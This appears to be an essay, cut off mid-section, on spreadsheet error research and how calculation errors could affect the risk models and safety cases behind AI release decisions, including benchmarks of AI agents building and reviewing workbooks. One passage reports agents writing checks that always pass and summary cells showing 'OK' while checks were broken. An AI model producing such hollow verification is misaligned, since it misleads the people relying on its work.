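# Spreadsheet error research and the risk models behind AI release decisions

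## Spreadsheet errors, safety cases and risk models

Spreadsheet error researchers study the mistakes people make when they build and use spreadsheets. They measure how often the mistakes occur and how many a reviewer finds. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, trace the problem to the personal computer, which in the 1980s moved software development from professionals to millions of office workers, few of them trained. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has collected much of the evidence since. His *Spreadsheet Errors* (2000) reviewed fifteen years of studies, all of which found that errors are common and non-trivial.

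Companies that develop large AI models try to show that a model is safe enough before they release it, and their argument sometimes includes an estimate of the harm the model will cause. If that estimate is wrong because somebody multiplied the wrong quantities, the decision to release the model may be wrong too.

The comparison is limited because the published AI risk calculations are not spreadsheets. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents its calculation as an interactive web calculator, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, links to it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sets out a network of linked probabilities from which a program draws samples. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic,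 the developer of the Claude models, has written its risk as a formula and rated the terms in words such as "low". No AI developer appears to have published a spreadsheet workbook behind a release decision. Developers have also said little about the software they use for such calculations internally, so they may use spreadsheets heavily or hardly at all.

The research may apply anyway, because Panko (2016) argues in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* that "spreadsheet programs are not error-prone. People are error prone." He compared error counts from industrial software projects with counts from laboratory spreadsheets and found similar rates before heavy testing, at a few errors per hundred lines or cells. If he is right, someone who writes a risk model in a programming language should make mistakes about as often as someone who builds it in Excel. The number of mistakes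 that survive may differ, though, because professional programmers spend a large part of their time on testing and most spreadsheet builders do not. Nobody outside the AI companies knows where their risk calculations fall between these two levels of testing.

### How a spreadsheet calculates

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells, each with an address such as B2 (column B, row 2). A cell can hold a label, an input (a number someone typed in) or a formula, which computes a value from other cells. The example below uses invented figures, in dollars, for a firm that is deciding whether to insure its three warehouses fully against theft.

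| Row | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | North | South | Port | All sites |
| 2 | Attempted thefts a year | 40 | 20 | 10 | |
| 3 | Share that succeed | 5% | 10% | 20% | |
| 4 | Loss per successful theft | 20,000 | 15,000 | 25,000 | |
| 5 | Expected yearly loss | 40,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 120,000 |
| 6 | Yearly premium | | | | 100,000 |
| 7 | Expected saving from insurance | | | | 20,000 |

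Cell B5 shows 40,000 but contains the formula `=B2*B3*B4`. The program uses these references to fetch the values in the three cells, and it recalculates the result when anyone changes one of them. The builder writes the formula once and copies it to the right, and the program adjusts the references to make `=C2*C3*C4` and then `=D2*D3*D4`. Researchers call the formula in B5 a unique formula, or root formula, to distinguish it from its copies. A mistake in B5 can put three wrong numbers in row 5, but Panko's counting rule treats it as one error.

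Cell E5 adds up the row with `=SUM(B5:D5)`, and E7 subtracts the premium with `=E5-E6`. E7 depends on E5, which depends on three formulas, which depend on nine inputs. In a chain like this, an error in any earlier cell carries through to the bottom line, the final value that someone acts on.

The more formulas a result depends on, the more likely it is to contain an error. If each formula has a probability p of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n formulas is wrong is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p were 1%, for example, a result that depends on 25 formulas would have a 22% chance of containing an error, and one that depends on 100 would have a 63% chance. These figures are rough, because real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, but they show how most large spreadsheets can have a wrong answer even when the cell error rate (the share of formula cells that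 are wrong) is low. Some studies divide by all cells instead of only formula cells, which usually makes the rate look lower.

### Kinds of error

Most of the experiments use a classification that Panko and his colleague Richard Halverson proposed in 1996. Panko sets it out and criticises it in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008).

Panko and Halverson first separate quantitative errors, which make a number wrong now, from qualitative errors, which are risky practices that may make one wrong later. Suppose the builder of the warehouse sheet types the premium into the formula in E7, writing `=E5-100000` instead of `=E5-E6`. The answer is still 20,000, so this is a qualitative error. If a colleague updates the premium in E6 next year, E7 will still subtract the old premium and the saving will be wrong.

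Quantitative errors divide further by cause. Mechanical errors are slips of typing or pointing. For example, if the builder drags the mouse one column short, E5 becomes `=SUM(B5:C5)`, the total falls to 70,000, and insurance looks like a waste of 30,000 dollars a year.

A logic error is a wrong formula that the builder meant to write. For example, he might calculate the total by multiplying all 70 attempted thefts by the plain average of the three success rates and by that of the three losses. This gives about $163,000 instead of the correct $120,000, even though every cell reference is the one he intended. Some logic errors come from weak mathematics and others from not knowing the field, such as accounting. Panko and Halverson also noticed that some are obvious once a colleague points them out, while the group ignores warnings about others. They called the second kind Cassandra errors.

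An omission error leaves out something the model needs. For example, a firm might ask for the cost of repairing broken doors, and the builder might forget to include it. Each formula still matches its label, so a reader checking the cells sees nothing wrong. Panko's 2016 paper describes omissions as especially dangerous because reviewers rarely find them.

The scheme works well in a laboratory. In one experiment, two researchers agreed on all 209 quantitative errors and disagreed only over how to classify a mistake that three participants had made, adding expenses to revenues instead of subtracting them. One researcher called it a logic error and the other a mechanical error, and they settled on mechanical. Powell and colleagues doubt that the scheme transfers to files in everyday use. An outside auditor sees only the finished cell, and so can't tell whether `=SUM(B5:C5)` came from a slip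 of the mouse or a sincere belief that Port belongs to somebody else. They also find the distinction between quantitative and qualitative errors vague. Terms vary between studies too. In the scheme that Powell and colleagues developed for their own audits, "omission" has a much narrower meaning, a formula that points to a blank cell.

All of these errors are in the file itself or in how it differs from what someone asked for. A formulation error comes earlier and produces a model that calculates correctly but represents the wrong problem. Our warehouse firm compares its average loss with the premium, when it may need to know whether one terrible year would bankrupt it. Checking every cell would not reveal this. The line between formulation and omission isn't sharp, however. Forgotten repairs are an omission because someone asked for them; if nobody at the firm had ever thought of repairs,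 leaving them out would be closer to a formulation error. Panko came to think his omission category was too narrow, and *Thinking is Bad* (2008) replaces it with a broader class of "modeling errors".

People can also misuse a correct spreadsheet. A manager may read the 120,000 dollars as the worst case when it is an average, or enter last year's theft figures. He may also type a number over the formula in E5, which gives the right answer today but won't update when the inputs change. Panko concedes that the 1996 scheme covered none of this, because he and Halverson had studied only how people build and inspect spreadsheets.

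### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear power and aviation industries have relied on them for decades. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, name four parts: objectives for the system, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case applies. The reader assumes that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise. Typically the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to whoever makes the decision.

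The argument is usually a tree of claims. In the example that Clymer and colleagues wrote for an imaginary developer, the top claim is that an AI assistant does not raise a certain class of risk above a threshold. That claim rests on smaller, testable ones, such as that the harmful requests used in testing resemble those real users would make, and that the people hired to break the safeguards are on average more competent than the amateurs the developer is worried about. If a lower claim fails, the claims resting on it lose their support.

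Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case in which the developer argues that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe and supports this with test results. This argument requires no calculation, but the developer can no longer make it as models become more capable. The developer then has to argue that safeguards keep the risk low enough, and it is natural to define "low enough" with a number.

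### Risk models and thresholds

A risk model is a calculation that turns evidence and expert judgements into an estimate of expected harm. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe how the risk model produces probabilities and severities, which the safety case uses as evidence in an argument about deployment. The calculation can be simple. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply how often an attack starts by how likely it is to succeed and how much harm it does, as in row 5 of the warehouse sheet. Because there are few records of harm done with AI, they ask experts for ranges for the inputs. They then use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from those ranges and reports the spread of results.

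A developer mostly wants to know the uplift, which is the harm expected with the AI model available minus the harm expected without it. The result must not exceed a risk threshold, the level of estimated risk above which the developer says it will not release the model. Buhl and colleagues give an example limit of one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. The scheme of Clymer and colleagues applies the threshold mechanically. The developer may not release an assistant whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold, and after release it must act before a rising estimate reaches that level.

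When a release decision depends on a threshold, a calculation error changes the decision only if it moves the estimate across that threshold. Suppose a developer expects 2.0 deaths a year from some kind of attack without its model and 2.3 with it, an uplift of 0.3, and releases the model because its limit on uplift is 0.5. If a mistaken cell reference has halved the uplift, the true figure is 0.6 and the developer has exceeded its own limit without knowing it. If the same mistake had turned 0.2 into 0.1, the decision would have been the same. Clymer and colleagues want the estimates to err on the side of caution, which protects only against errors smaller than the margin.

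In practice, few developers have a rule this precise. Murray and colleagues observe that companies base their thresholds on what a model can do, not on the resulting risk. Jackson and colleagues find the thresholds largely qualitative, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" that nobody has quantified. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Past that threshold, the policy recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic's risk ratings are also verbal. Its *Risk Report* (2026), issued in February, put the risk of sabotage by its models at "very low but not negligible". Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)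 that by August the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings (models acting on goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

There are exceptions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades companies on safety, credited xAI with quantitative thresholds and Meta with thresholds based on outcomes, but criticized xAI for not specifying how crossing a threshold leads to any countermeasure. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority. When a threshold is stated in words rather than as a number, a wrong cell or line of code affects the decision less directly, because people weigh the resulting figure along with everything else.

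Some spreadsheet errors would take a different form or become less likely in a risk model written as code. A programmer can still pick the wrong variable, which is a mechanical error, but a loop replaces most copied formulas, and a user is less likely to overwrite a formula by accident. Logic errors, omissions and formulation errors can occur without a spreadsheet, or even numbers. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic's August formula covers eight pathways to catastrophe and has a separate term for any others. Anthropic rates that term low, but the post finds the company's reasoning unsatisfying because it amounts to having tried hard to think of other pathways. A simulation wouldn't reveal a missing pathway either, because random draws carry the experts' uncertainty about the inputs through the formulas without testing the formulas. If the model omits a step,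 the range of results can be wrong without being any wider.

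## Experiments on building spreadsheets

Most estimates of the cell error rate come from laboratory experiments. Each participant builds a spreadsheet from a word problem with one correct solution, and the researcher compares the spreadsheet with that solution. Knowing the solution lets the researcher count errors that an outside auditor would miss.

Several of these experiments use the Wall task, which Panko and his colleague Sprague designed to be simple and to need no specialist knowledge. The participant prepares two bids for a wall 20 feet long, 6 feet tall and 2 feet thick, one in lava rock at $3 a cubic foot and one in brick at $2. A crew of two works three eight-hour days at $10 an hour each. Fringe benefits add 20% to wages, and the profit margin adds 30% to the total cost. Labour comes to 2 × 3 × 8 × $10 = $480, or $576 with benefits, and the lava rock costs $720. The lava bid is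 therefore 1.3 × ($576 + $720) = $1,684.80.

In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko had 72 business students build a spreadsheet whose model solution has only 25 cells, and 38% of their spreadsheets contained an error. The students made few mistakes, about 0.4 per spreadsheet, or 1.7% of cells.

### The laboratory error rate

Panko's 2016 paper reports an average cell error rate of 3.9% across 14 development experiments, in which 967 people worked alone on various tasks. Panko compares this with error rates in industrial software of 1.9% to 3.7% of lines of code, taken from four large collections of inspections, two of them from Cisco and AT&T. The comparison is rough because a line of code isn't a cell. Inspectors also miss some errors, so the programmers' true error rate was probably higher than the inspectors' count.

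The cell error rates behind the average vary widely, from 1% to 21% in the table of experiments that Panko published in 2000. Some of the variation comes from how errors were counted. The study with 21% looked only at formula cells and counted mistakes before participants could correct them. Another, with 7% to 17%, looked only at cells that link one worksheet to another. The task also matters. Students working alone got about 2% of cells wrong on the Wall task and about 5% when they built a company's income statement. A range of 1% to 5% is therefore a safer assumption than 3.9%.

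People building spreadsheets make many more errors than they leave in the finished file. Floyd and Pyun (1987), in *Errors in Spreadsheet Use*, videotaped 14 experienced users doing four tasks and counted over 450 errors, about eight per person per task. According to Powell and colleagues, builders correct most such errors at once. Laboratory error rates mostly measure the errors that remain after these corrections.

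### What people get wrong

The best-known early experiment is by Brown and Gould, who in 1987 had nine highly experienced developers build three spreadsheets each. Excluding omissions, 44% of the 27 spreadsheets had errors. Including them raised the figure to 63%, so five spreadsheets were wrong only because something was missing. Every developer made at least one error. Brown and Gould recorded keystrokes and video, which let them see how the mistakes happened. According to Powell and colleagues, 15 errors led to wrong numbers, of which 11 were in formulas and three were typing mistakes. The developers spent little time planning before they started.

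Two of Panko's experiments divide errors by type. In one, with Halverson, 45% were logic errors, 23% mechanical errors and 31% omissions. In the Wall experiment, with Sprague, the shares were 44%, 3% and 53%. Panko attributes the large share of omissions to the wording of the task, which gives the size of the crew, the number of days and the hours per day in two short sentences. In almost all the omissions, students left out one of these three numbers, which he calls a lapse caused by overloaded memory. A student who forgets that the crew has two people bids $1,310.40 for the lava wall, which is 22% too low.

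If the wording of a problem can change the mix of errors this much, we can infer little from the shares about other kinds of work. Logic errors made up nearly half of the total both times, but that may be a coincidence. Still, both experiments suggest that a reviewer who looks only for typing and pointing mistakes will miss most of the errors.

### From a wrong cell to a wrong answer

If each of n independent formulas has probability p of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at the laboratory average of 3.9%, rather than the 1% in the earlier example, a model with 25 formulas has a 63% chance of containing an error, and one with 100 has a 98% chance.

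The Wall task can be used to check this formula because several groups have built the same 25-cell model. The table uses results that Panko collected, including those from an experiment by Teo and Tan.

| Participants | Models | Cell error rate | Models with errors | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates (Panko and Sprague) | 102 | 2.2% | 35% | 43% |
| Undergraduates (Teo and Tan) | 168 | 2.1% | 42% | 41% |
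| MBA students with little or no experience | 26 | 2.1% | 35% | 41% |
| Experienced MBA students | 17 | 1.1% | 24% | 24% |

The prediction is close for two of the groups and somewhat high for the other two. One reason it can run high is that some people make more errors than others. If half of all builders never made a mistake and the other half got 7.8% of their formulas wrong, the average would still be 3.9%, but 43% of models with 25 formulas would contain an error, instead of 63%. With 100 formulas, the figure would be 50% instead of 98%. Real builders do not divide this neatly, but in a later experiment Panko found that many students made no errors while a few made a great many, and three handed in work that did not resemble an income statement.

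Formulas also differ in how risky they are, and this has the opposite effect. For a given average error rate, the chance of at least one error is lowest when every formula is equally risky. In *Kale* (2026), a test of a new spreadsheet program, some participants performed risky operations in an ordinary one. For four of the five risks studied, they made the error 30% to 83% of the time. One step that goes wrong half the time adds as much risk as 17 formulas that each have a 3.9% error rate.

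The formula is therefore good enough to show that a large untested model probably contains an error, but not to distinguish 90% from 98%.

An error in the file also doesn't always make the answer wrong. In a model as small as the Wall task, nearly every cell feeds into a bid, but a large workbook has cells that the final result never uses, so n should include only the formulas that result depends on. Two errors can also cancel out. More importantly, these experiments score a model as right or wrong, regardless of the size of the error. Someone who types $3.01 for the price of rock bids $3.12 too much, and this counts the same as forgetting half the crew. Of the topics Powell and colleagues reviewed, researchers had studied the impact of errors the least. The size of the error matters most to a developer comparing a risk estimate with a threshold, and the laboratory error rate doesn't measure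 it.

### Experience, stress and working in groups

Experience reduces errors less than one might expect. In the table above, MBA students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet development experience had half the cell error rate of their inexperienced classmates. But there were only 17 experienced students, and Panko and Sprague found no significant difference between the groups. Panko also cites Swain and Guttman, who studied human reliability more generally. They estimated that novices' error rate is at most twice that of skilled workers and saw little improvement after about six months on the job.

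Stress may matter more. By the same estimates, moderately high stress doubles a skilled worker's error rate on a fixed procedure and multiplies it by five on a task that requires diagnosis and decisions. Very low stress also doubles the error rate. Building a risk model shortly before a planned release seems to fit the fivefold case. However, these multipliers don't come from spreadsheet experiments, so multiplying 3.9% by five would be a guess.

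Groups sometimes did much better than individuals. In one experiment, 86% of students working alone produced a wrong income statement, compared with 27% of groups of three. The cell error rate was 4.6% for individuals and 1.0% for groups. That experiment had only 15 groups, and the difference was smaller in an earlier experiment, where 79% of individuals, 78% of pairs and 64% of groups of four got their model wrong.

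Written advice has had modest effects. Powell and colleagues describe an experiment by Kruck, who gave students guidance on planning, on simple formulas or on testing. Each kind of guidance reduced the average number of errors from 6.4 to between 4.2 and 4.6. Many guides recommend putting all inputs in a separate section, but in an unpublished study Panko found that this made almost no difference to error rates.

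### Overconfidence

Brown and Gould's developers were "quite confident" in their spreadsheets, rating their confidence four on a scale of five, although most of the spreadsheets were wrong. Because such a rating is hard to compare with an error rate, Panko (2003), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, asked students for a probability. After building the income statement, those who had worked alone put the chance that they had made an error at 18% on average. The actual error rate was the 86% mentioned above. When Panko showed one class these results and asked who thought they were among the few with a correct spreadsheet, well over half raised their hands.

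In a second experiment, he tested whether a warning would help. He had 55 students build two models, the Wall task and a harder income statement. About half of them first read that 40% of earlier students had got the Wall task wrong and 80% had got the income statement wrong. Before starting, the warned students put their chance of error at 56% on average, compared with 37% in the other group. Of the warned students, 25% got both models right, compared with 7% of the others.

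This evidence is weaker than the percentages make it seem. Seven of the 28 warned students got every model right, compared with two of the 27 who were not warned. That difference is significant at the 5% level only if one assumes beforehand that a warning could not do harm, and the improvement on each individual task was not significant. A warning takes almost no effort, so it may be worth giving anyway, but three quarters of the warned students still got at least one model wrong.

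Panko also asked the students to estimate the chance of an error in a single cell. Their average answer, 12.5%, was several times too high. By the formula above, that rate would make an error in the 25-cell Wall model 96.5% likely, yet the students thought they would probably get the model right or had about an even chance. They overestimated the risk in each cell but still underestimated the risk for the whole model. They do not seem to have worked out how small risks add up over a long calculation, which is a worrying mistake for anyone estimating the risk of a long chain of events.

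### What students and short tasks cannot show

Powell and colleagues warn against applying laboratory error rates to spreadsheets in real use. A laboratory spreadsheet is small, and one person builds it quickly and rarely uses it again. A company's spreadsheet is typically large, and a team develops it over a long period and uses it repeatedly. People will discover some errors as they use it and introduce others as they change it.

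The laboratory rate could be too high or too low for professional work. Panko's students took part for extra credit and lost nothing if they were wrong, so they had little reason to check. He also excluded accounting and finance students from the first overconfidence experiment because they knew too much about the task. The 86% therefore comes from people building an income statement without specialist training. On the other hand, the word problems were short and contained every fact the students needed. Panko defends the rate by arguing that students and experienced developers have had similar error rates in direct comparisons, and that the few audits that counted errors by cell found rates of about the same size.

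The design cannot measure formulation error, because the researcher has already decided what the model is about and the participant only has to translate it into formulas. AI developers have no complete list of the ways people could misuse a model, and no solution to check their work against. We can use the experiments to estimate how often people make mistakes in carrying out a risk calculation, but not how often they choose the wrong calculation.

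### Workbooks built by AI systems

In all of these experiments, a person writes the formulas. Staff at an AI company can now give that work to an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, and they probably do so more than most people. No company has disclosed how much of its risk calculation an agent wrote.

Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, gave a British version of the Wall task to 20 models that are now old, allowing a direct comparison with the human experiments. Sixteen produced the right bids, a failure rate of 20%, compared with 35% to 42% among undergraduates. In all four wrong answers, the difference between the stone and brick bids was right to within about a pound, so the mistake must have been in the cost of labour, where the students also went wrong. However, the Wall task has been in print since the 1990s, and the models may have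 been trained on it.

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), which gives agents partly finished business workbooks to complete, has the closest thing to a cell error rate for AI. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got 92% of the target cells right in simple templates and 90% in financial models, so its error rate of 8% to 10% was over twice the human average. But this method counts every cell that inherits a wrong value as another error, whereas Panko counts only the original mistake. The templates had 66 cells to change on average. If each had an independent 8% chance of being wrong, fewer than one template in 200 would be completely right, but 53% were. The model's rate of original mistakes must therefore have been much lower than 8%, and agents have improved since.

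In *MBABench-2.0*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) had more recent agents build financial models from scratch. The longest of the 101 tasks would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. A workbook counted as accurate only if it answered every question about the results correctly, and one task had 130 questions. The best agent produced accurate workbooks for 59% of tasks rated medium or harder and 45% of those rated hard. There is no human baseline, so we don't know how many professionals would have done better. *MBABench* (2026), the first version of the benchmark, found that many commercial products could already do easier tasks satisfactorily.

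The agents' mistakes differ from those of the students. Poeltl and colleagues attribute 44% of the inaccurate workbooks to misread instructions, such as paying a full monthly salary twice a month. Another 28% came from poor professional judgment, and only 11% from building the model incorrectly when the instructions were clear. Among the strongest agents, those running Claude and GPT models, misreading and poor judgment accounted for 85% of the failures. Some agents misread instructions in the same way. On one task, seven agents reported an account's balance when the question asked how much it had changed, giving 933.6 million instead of 26.4 million. Having several agents build the same model and comparing their answers would do little to catch a mistake like this.

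The agents' own checks also didn't help much. One agent set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest values from those years, which is always true of an average. In dozens of workbooks, the cell meant to summarise all the checks could show "OK" while some of them were broken.

Agents also leave things out when they only have to read a workbook. Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026), in *GDP.xlsx*, asked them 70 questions of the kind a colleague might ask about a file, and the best model met every requirement in 38.3% of attempts. In each of the four failures they examined closely, the answer left out evidence that was in the file. For example, one agent's list of tenancies omitted three that qualified only because of a clause on another sheet. The authors chose tasks on which AI models had already failed, so the 38.3% is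 a poor guide to performance on ordinary questions. But the failures resemble the omissions in the human experiments.

For a risk model that a person writes by hand, 1% to 5% is still a reasonable estimate of the error rate before testing, but it is probably too high for one built by a leading agent. If the agent got 3.9% of unique formulas wrong, a workbook with a 45% chance of being fully correct would have only about 20 of them, and a model that takes a professional many hours surely has more. If the hard tasks needed 200 unique formulas each, the agent's error rate would be about 0.4%.

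An error rate per formula may also be the wrong measure for agents. If an agent misreads one instruction, a hundred formulas can be wrong even though each correctly implements the agent's reading. The chance of an error then depends less on the length of the spreadsheet than on how many instructions the agent could misunderstand and how many decisions it had to make for itself.

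## Experiments on finding errors

Experiments on building spreadsheets suggest that a large untested spreadsheet probably contains an error, so its accuracy depends heavily on how many errors a reviewer removes. In most experiments on reviewing, the researcher seeds a correct spreadsheet with a known number of errors and asks people to find them. The detection rate is the share of those errors that a participant finds.

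Suppose a researcher alters the warehouse sheet so that the total in E5 leaves out Port, the loss in C4 is 1,500 instead of 15,000, and E7 adds the premium instead of subtracting it. A reviewer who reports two of the three errors has a detection rate of 67%. Someone reviewing a real file can't calculate this rate, because they don't know how many errors it contains.

Panko counts nine such experiments, with over 1,000 participants in total. On average, participants found 60% of the errors. Builders typically get at least 95% of their cells right, so people are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. Panko reports similar results for proofreading, where people find 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of more complex ones.

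A detection rate of 60% leaves most large models with errors in them. The 100-formula model described earlier had a 98% chance of containing an error. If reviewers find 60% of the errors and fix them correctly, the error rate falls from 3.9% to about 1.6% per formula, but the chance that at least one error remains is still 79%. To get that chance below 5%, reviewers would have to find almost 99% of the errors.

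Having the best spreadsheet user in the office check a file for errors may not help much. Panko cites a 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues in which people with more spreadsheet experience worked faster but did not find more errors. He adds that experiments using the same inspection task gave about the same results whoever did the inspecting. However, a reviewer needs knowledge of the subject to recognise a wrong assumption, and that is different from spreadsheet experience.

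### Which errors reviewers miss

Some errors are much harder to find than others. In 2004 Warren Anderson asked 65 people with an average of 6.8 years of spreadsheet experience to inspect a spreadsheet with 15 planted errors. He also ran 11 auditing tools on the same file. The table shows some of his results, as reproduced in Aurigemma and Panko (2010), *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*.

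| Planted error | People who found it | Score of the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Formula omits a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Operations in the wrong order | 57% | 9% |
| 25 typed instead of C25 | 55% | 36% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% | 55% |
| Typing mistake in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Formula sums values that it should not | 17% | 0% |
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Error in a lookup function | 6% | 9% |
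| Year 2000 date problem | 2% | 36% |
| Average of all 15 errors | 37% | 27% |

Panko's 2016 paper gives the number of errors as 14, not 15. He reports that fewer than 40% of participants found half of them and that nobody found them all. More than 40% of these experienced users missed even the easiest error.

The errors that hardly anyone found are hard to see by reading. A number stored as text looks like any other number, but the SUM function skips it. If the 50,000 for Port in the warehouse sheet were stored this way, the total would be 70,000 and every formula would still look right. Lookup functions, which fetch a value from a table, are hard to check because the reviewer has to know how they behave when there is no exact match.

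Anderson's average detection rate of 37% is far below the 60% that Panko reports across experiments. His participants were experienced, so the likely reason is that he planted harder errors. Detection rates therefore depend heavily on which errors researchers plant, and the 60% average partly reflects those choices.

Panko warns, based on works about human error in general, that reviewers rarely find omissions, especially when the builder has misunderstood the situation. In Anderson's experiment, however, more people found the omitted variable than any other error.

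Both can be true, because only some omissions leave traces. If the builder of the warehouse sheet forgets to multiply by the share of thefts that succeed, that share is still in row 3, and a careful reader may notice that no formula uses it. The forgotten door repairs in the earlier example leave no trace. Aurigemma and Panko note that Anderson planted few errors in which required logic was missing altogether. We can therefore infer little from his 58% about whether a reviewer would notice that a risk model lacks a whole pathway to harm.

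### Reviewing in teams

Teams find more errors than individuals do. In an experiment Panko published in 1999, people working alone found 63% of the planted errors and teams of three found 83%. In the model with 100 formulas, an 83% detection rate would reduce the chance that an error remains to 49%, compared with 79% after one typical reviewer.

The improvement is smaller than it would be if reviewers found errors independently. Three people who each had an independent 63% chance of finding any given error would together find 95% of the errors. The teams probably fell short because their members tended to miss the same errors. For example, both results would fit if 45% of the errors were obvious to everyone and each person had a 32% chance of finding each of the rest. In that case a team of six would find about 95%, so extra reviewers would still help, but each would add less than the one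 before. A team can also leave out an error that one member found, if the others persuade that member that the cell is fine.

Many AI risk calculations are programs, so detection rates for software may be more relevant than those for spreadsheets, but Panko's papers give different figures. In his 2016 paper, Panko puts the detection rate of a single software inspector at 20% to 40%, citing experiments published between 1978 and 1997. Aurigemma and Panko put it at 40% to 60%, citing an earlier paper by Panko. Neither paper explains the difference.

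The difference matters when deciding how many reviewers to use. Three independent inspectors would together find 49% of errors if each found 20%, 78% if each found 40%, and 94% if each found 60%. According to Aurigemma and Panko, a round of formal code inspection, which uses a team, usually finds 60% to 80%. Since inspectors tend to miss the same errors, this fits an individual rate of about 40% or slightly more, where the two ranges meet. This inference is rough, because teams vary in size and inspection involves more than combining individual lists.

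### Natural errors and checking software

People who plant errors tend to choose ones that are simple to define, and they may never think of the mistakes that builders make without noticing. Aurigemma and Panko therefore used natural errors, from 44 spreadsheets in which business students had tried to build a two-year income statement for an imaginary maker of microwave slow cookers. The task had a single correct solution, so the researchers could identify all 97 errors.

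They then gave each spreadsheet to another student and said it might contain errors. These reviewers found 54 of the 97 errors, or 56%. (The paper gives the number of reviewers as 44 in one place and 33 in another.) This is close to the 60% average for planted errors, which suggests that the planted errors in most experiments were about as hard to find as natural ones. However, students both built and reviewed these spreadsheets.

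The researchers also tested the error checker in Microsoft Excel and a commercial product, Spreadsheet Professional. Both are static-analysis tools, which scan formulas and flag cells that look suspicious. Five students ran both tools on the same 44 spreadsheets. They already knew where the errors were and only had to judge whether a tool had flagged each one in a way that would help an inspector. The researchers told them to give the tools the benefit of the doubt.

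With 97 errors, five students and two tools, there were 970 chances to record a useful flag. The students recorded five, or 0.5%. This figure slightly understates the tools' performance, because all five students were judging the same two programs. One student recorded all five useful flags, each for a different error. By that student's generous standard, the two tools together flagged five of the 97 errors, or about 5%, which is less than a tenth of what people found.

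The tools did much better in Anderson's experiment, where they scored 27% on average. Because his 11 tools flagged different errors, together they flagged 13 of the 15, at least in part. In an earlier test by Nixon and O'Hara, tools scored between 27% and 84% on 17 errors planted in a version of a company's spreadsheet. However, Nixon himself planted the errors and judged whether the tools had found them.

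The most likely explanation for the gap is that researchers plant the kind of errors that tools are designed to detect. Of the natural errors, 84% were what Aurigemma and Panko call planning errors, in which the builder had the wrong formula or number in mind before typing it. Most logic errors are planning errors. A tool can flag a formula that differs from its neighbours, but a builder who misunderstands a tax rule will usually apply the same wrong formula consistently. Aurigemma and Panko compare the tools to a spelling checker, which catches "theb" but accepts "them" where the writer meant "then".

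Reviewers were also worse at finding planning errors. They found 48% of them, compared with 69% of execution errors, in which the builder had the right plan but mistyped something or pointed to the wrong cell. The tools' few successes followed the same pattern, so the tools did not make up for the reviewers' weaknesses. In Anderson's experiment, the tools did make up for them, at least for numbers stored as text and for the date problem.

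The test of natural errors may have understated how well the tools work, because the students did not use Spreadsheet Professional's map of which cells contain copies of the same formula. A break in the map's pattern can reveal an error. Aurigemma and Panko point out that when Powell, Baker and Lawson audited 50 spreadsheets from real organisations, they found 43% of their errors with such maps, another 35% with Spreadsheet Professional's automatic tests, and only 18% by inspecting the remaining formulas by eye. These percentages cover only the errors the auditors found. The auditors may have missed many planning errors, because they spent about three and a quarter hours on each spreadsheet and did not discuss its purpose with the person who built it.

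Running such a tool before a human review would be reasonable, because it takes little time and can find errors that people almost never see. However, a clean result is weak evidence that a spreadsheet is correct. A clean result from the equivalent tools for code is probably weak evidence too. Software companies use those tools widely, but only as a first check.

### AI systems as reviewers

Unlike a static-analysis tool, an AI model can read the labels and instructions and judge whether a formula does what it should, so it might also find planning errors. No published experiment appears to have compared the detection rates of people and current AI models on the same spreadsheets, but several studies test parts of this task.

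Thorne also gave his 20 older chatbots a small profit-and-loss spreadsheet with 12 planted errors. They found between two and 12, with an average of eight, or 67%. Most of the stronger models found wrong formula references, but many missed errors that a person might see at a glance, such as a unit price of 50 instead of 500. They were inconsistent at finding omissions, such as a profit formula that left out fixed costs. Their average is slightly above the human average, but the human experiments used different errors, and a few of the 12 here were only misspelled labels.

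The same chatbots did badly on a harder task. Thorne gave them formulas that sort the sides of a triangle by length and classify the triangle. The formulas contained four logic errors and used names such as "shortest" instead of cell addresses. No chatbot detected that two of the formulas returned the wrong side, and the best scored three out of eight points for finding and fixing the errors. These scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

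#### False alarms

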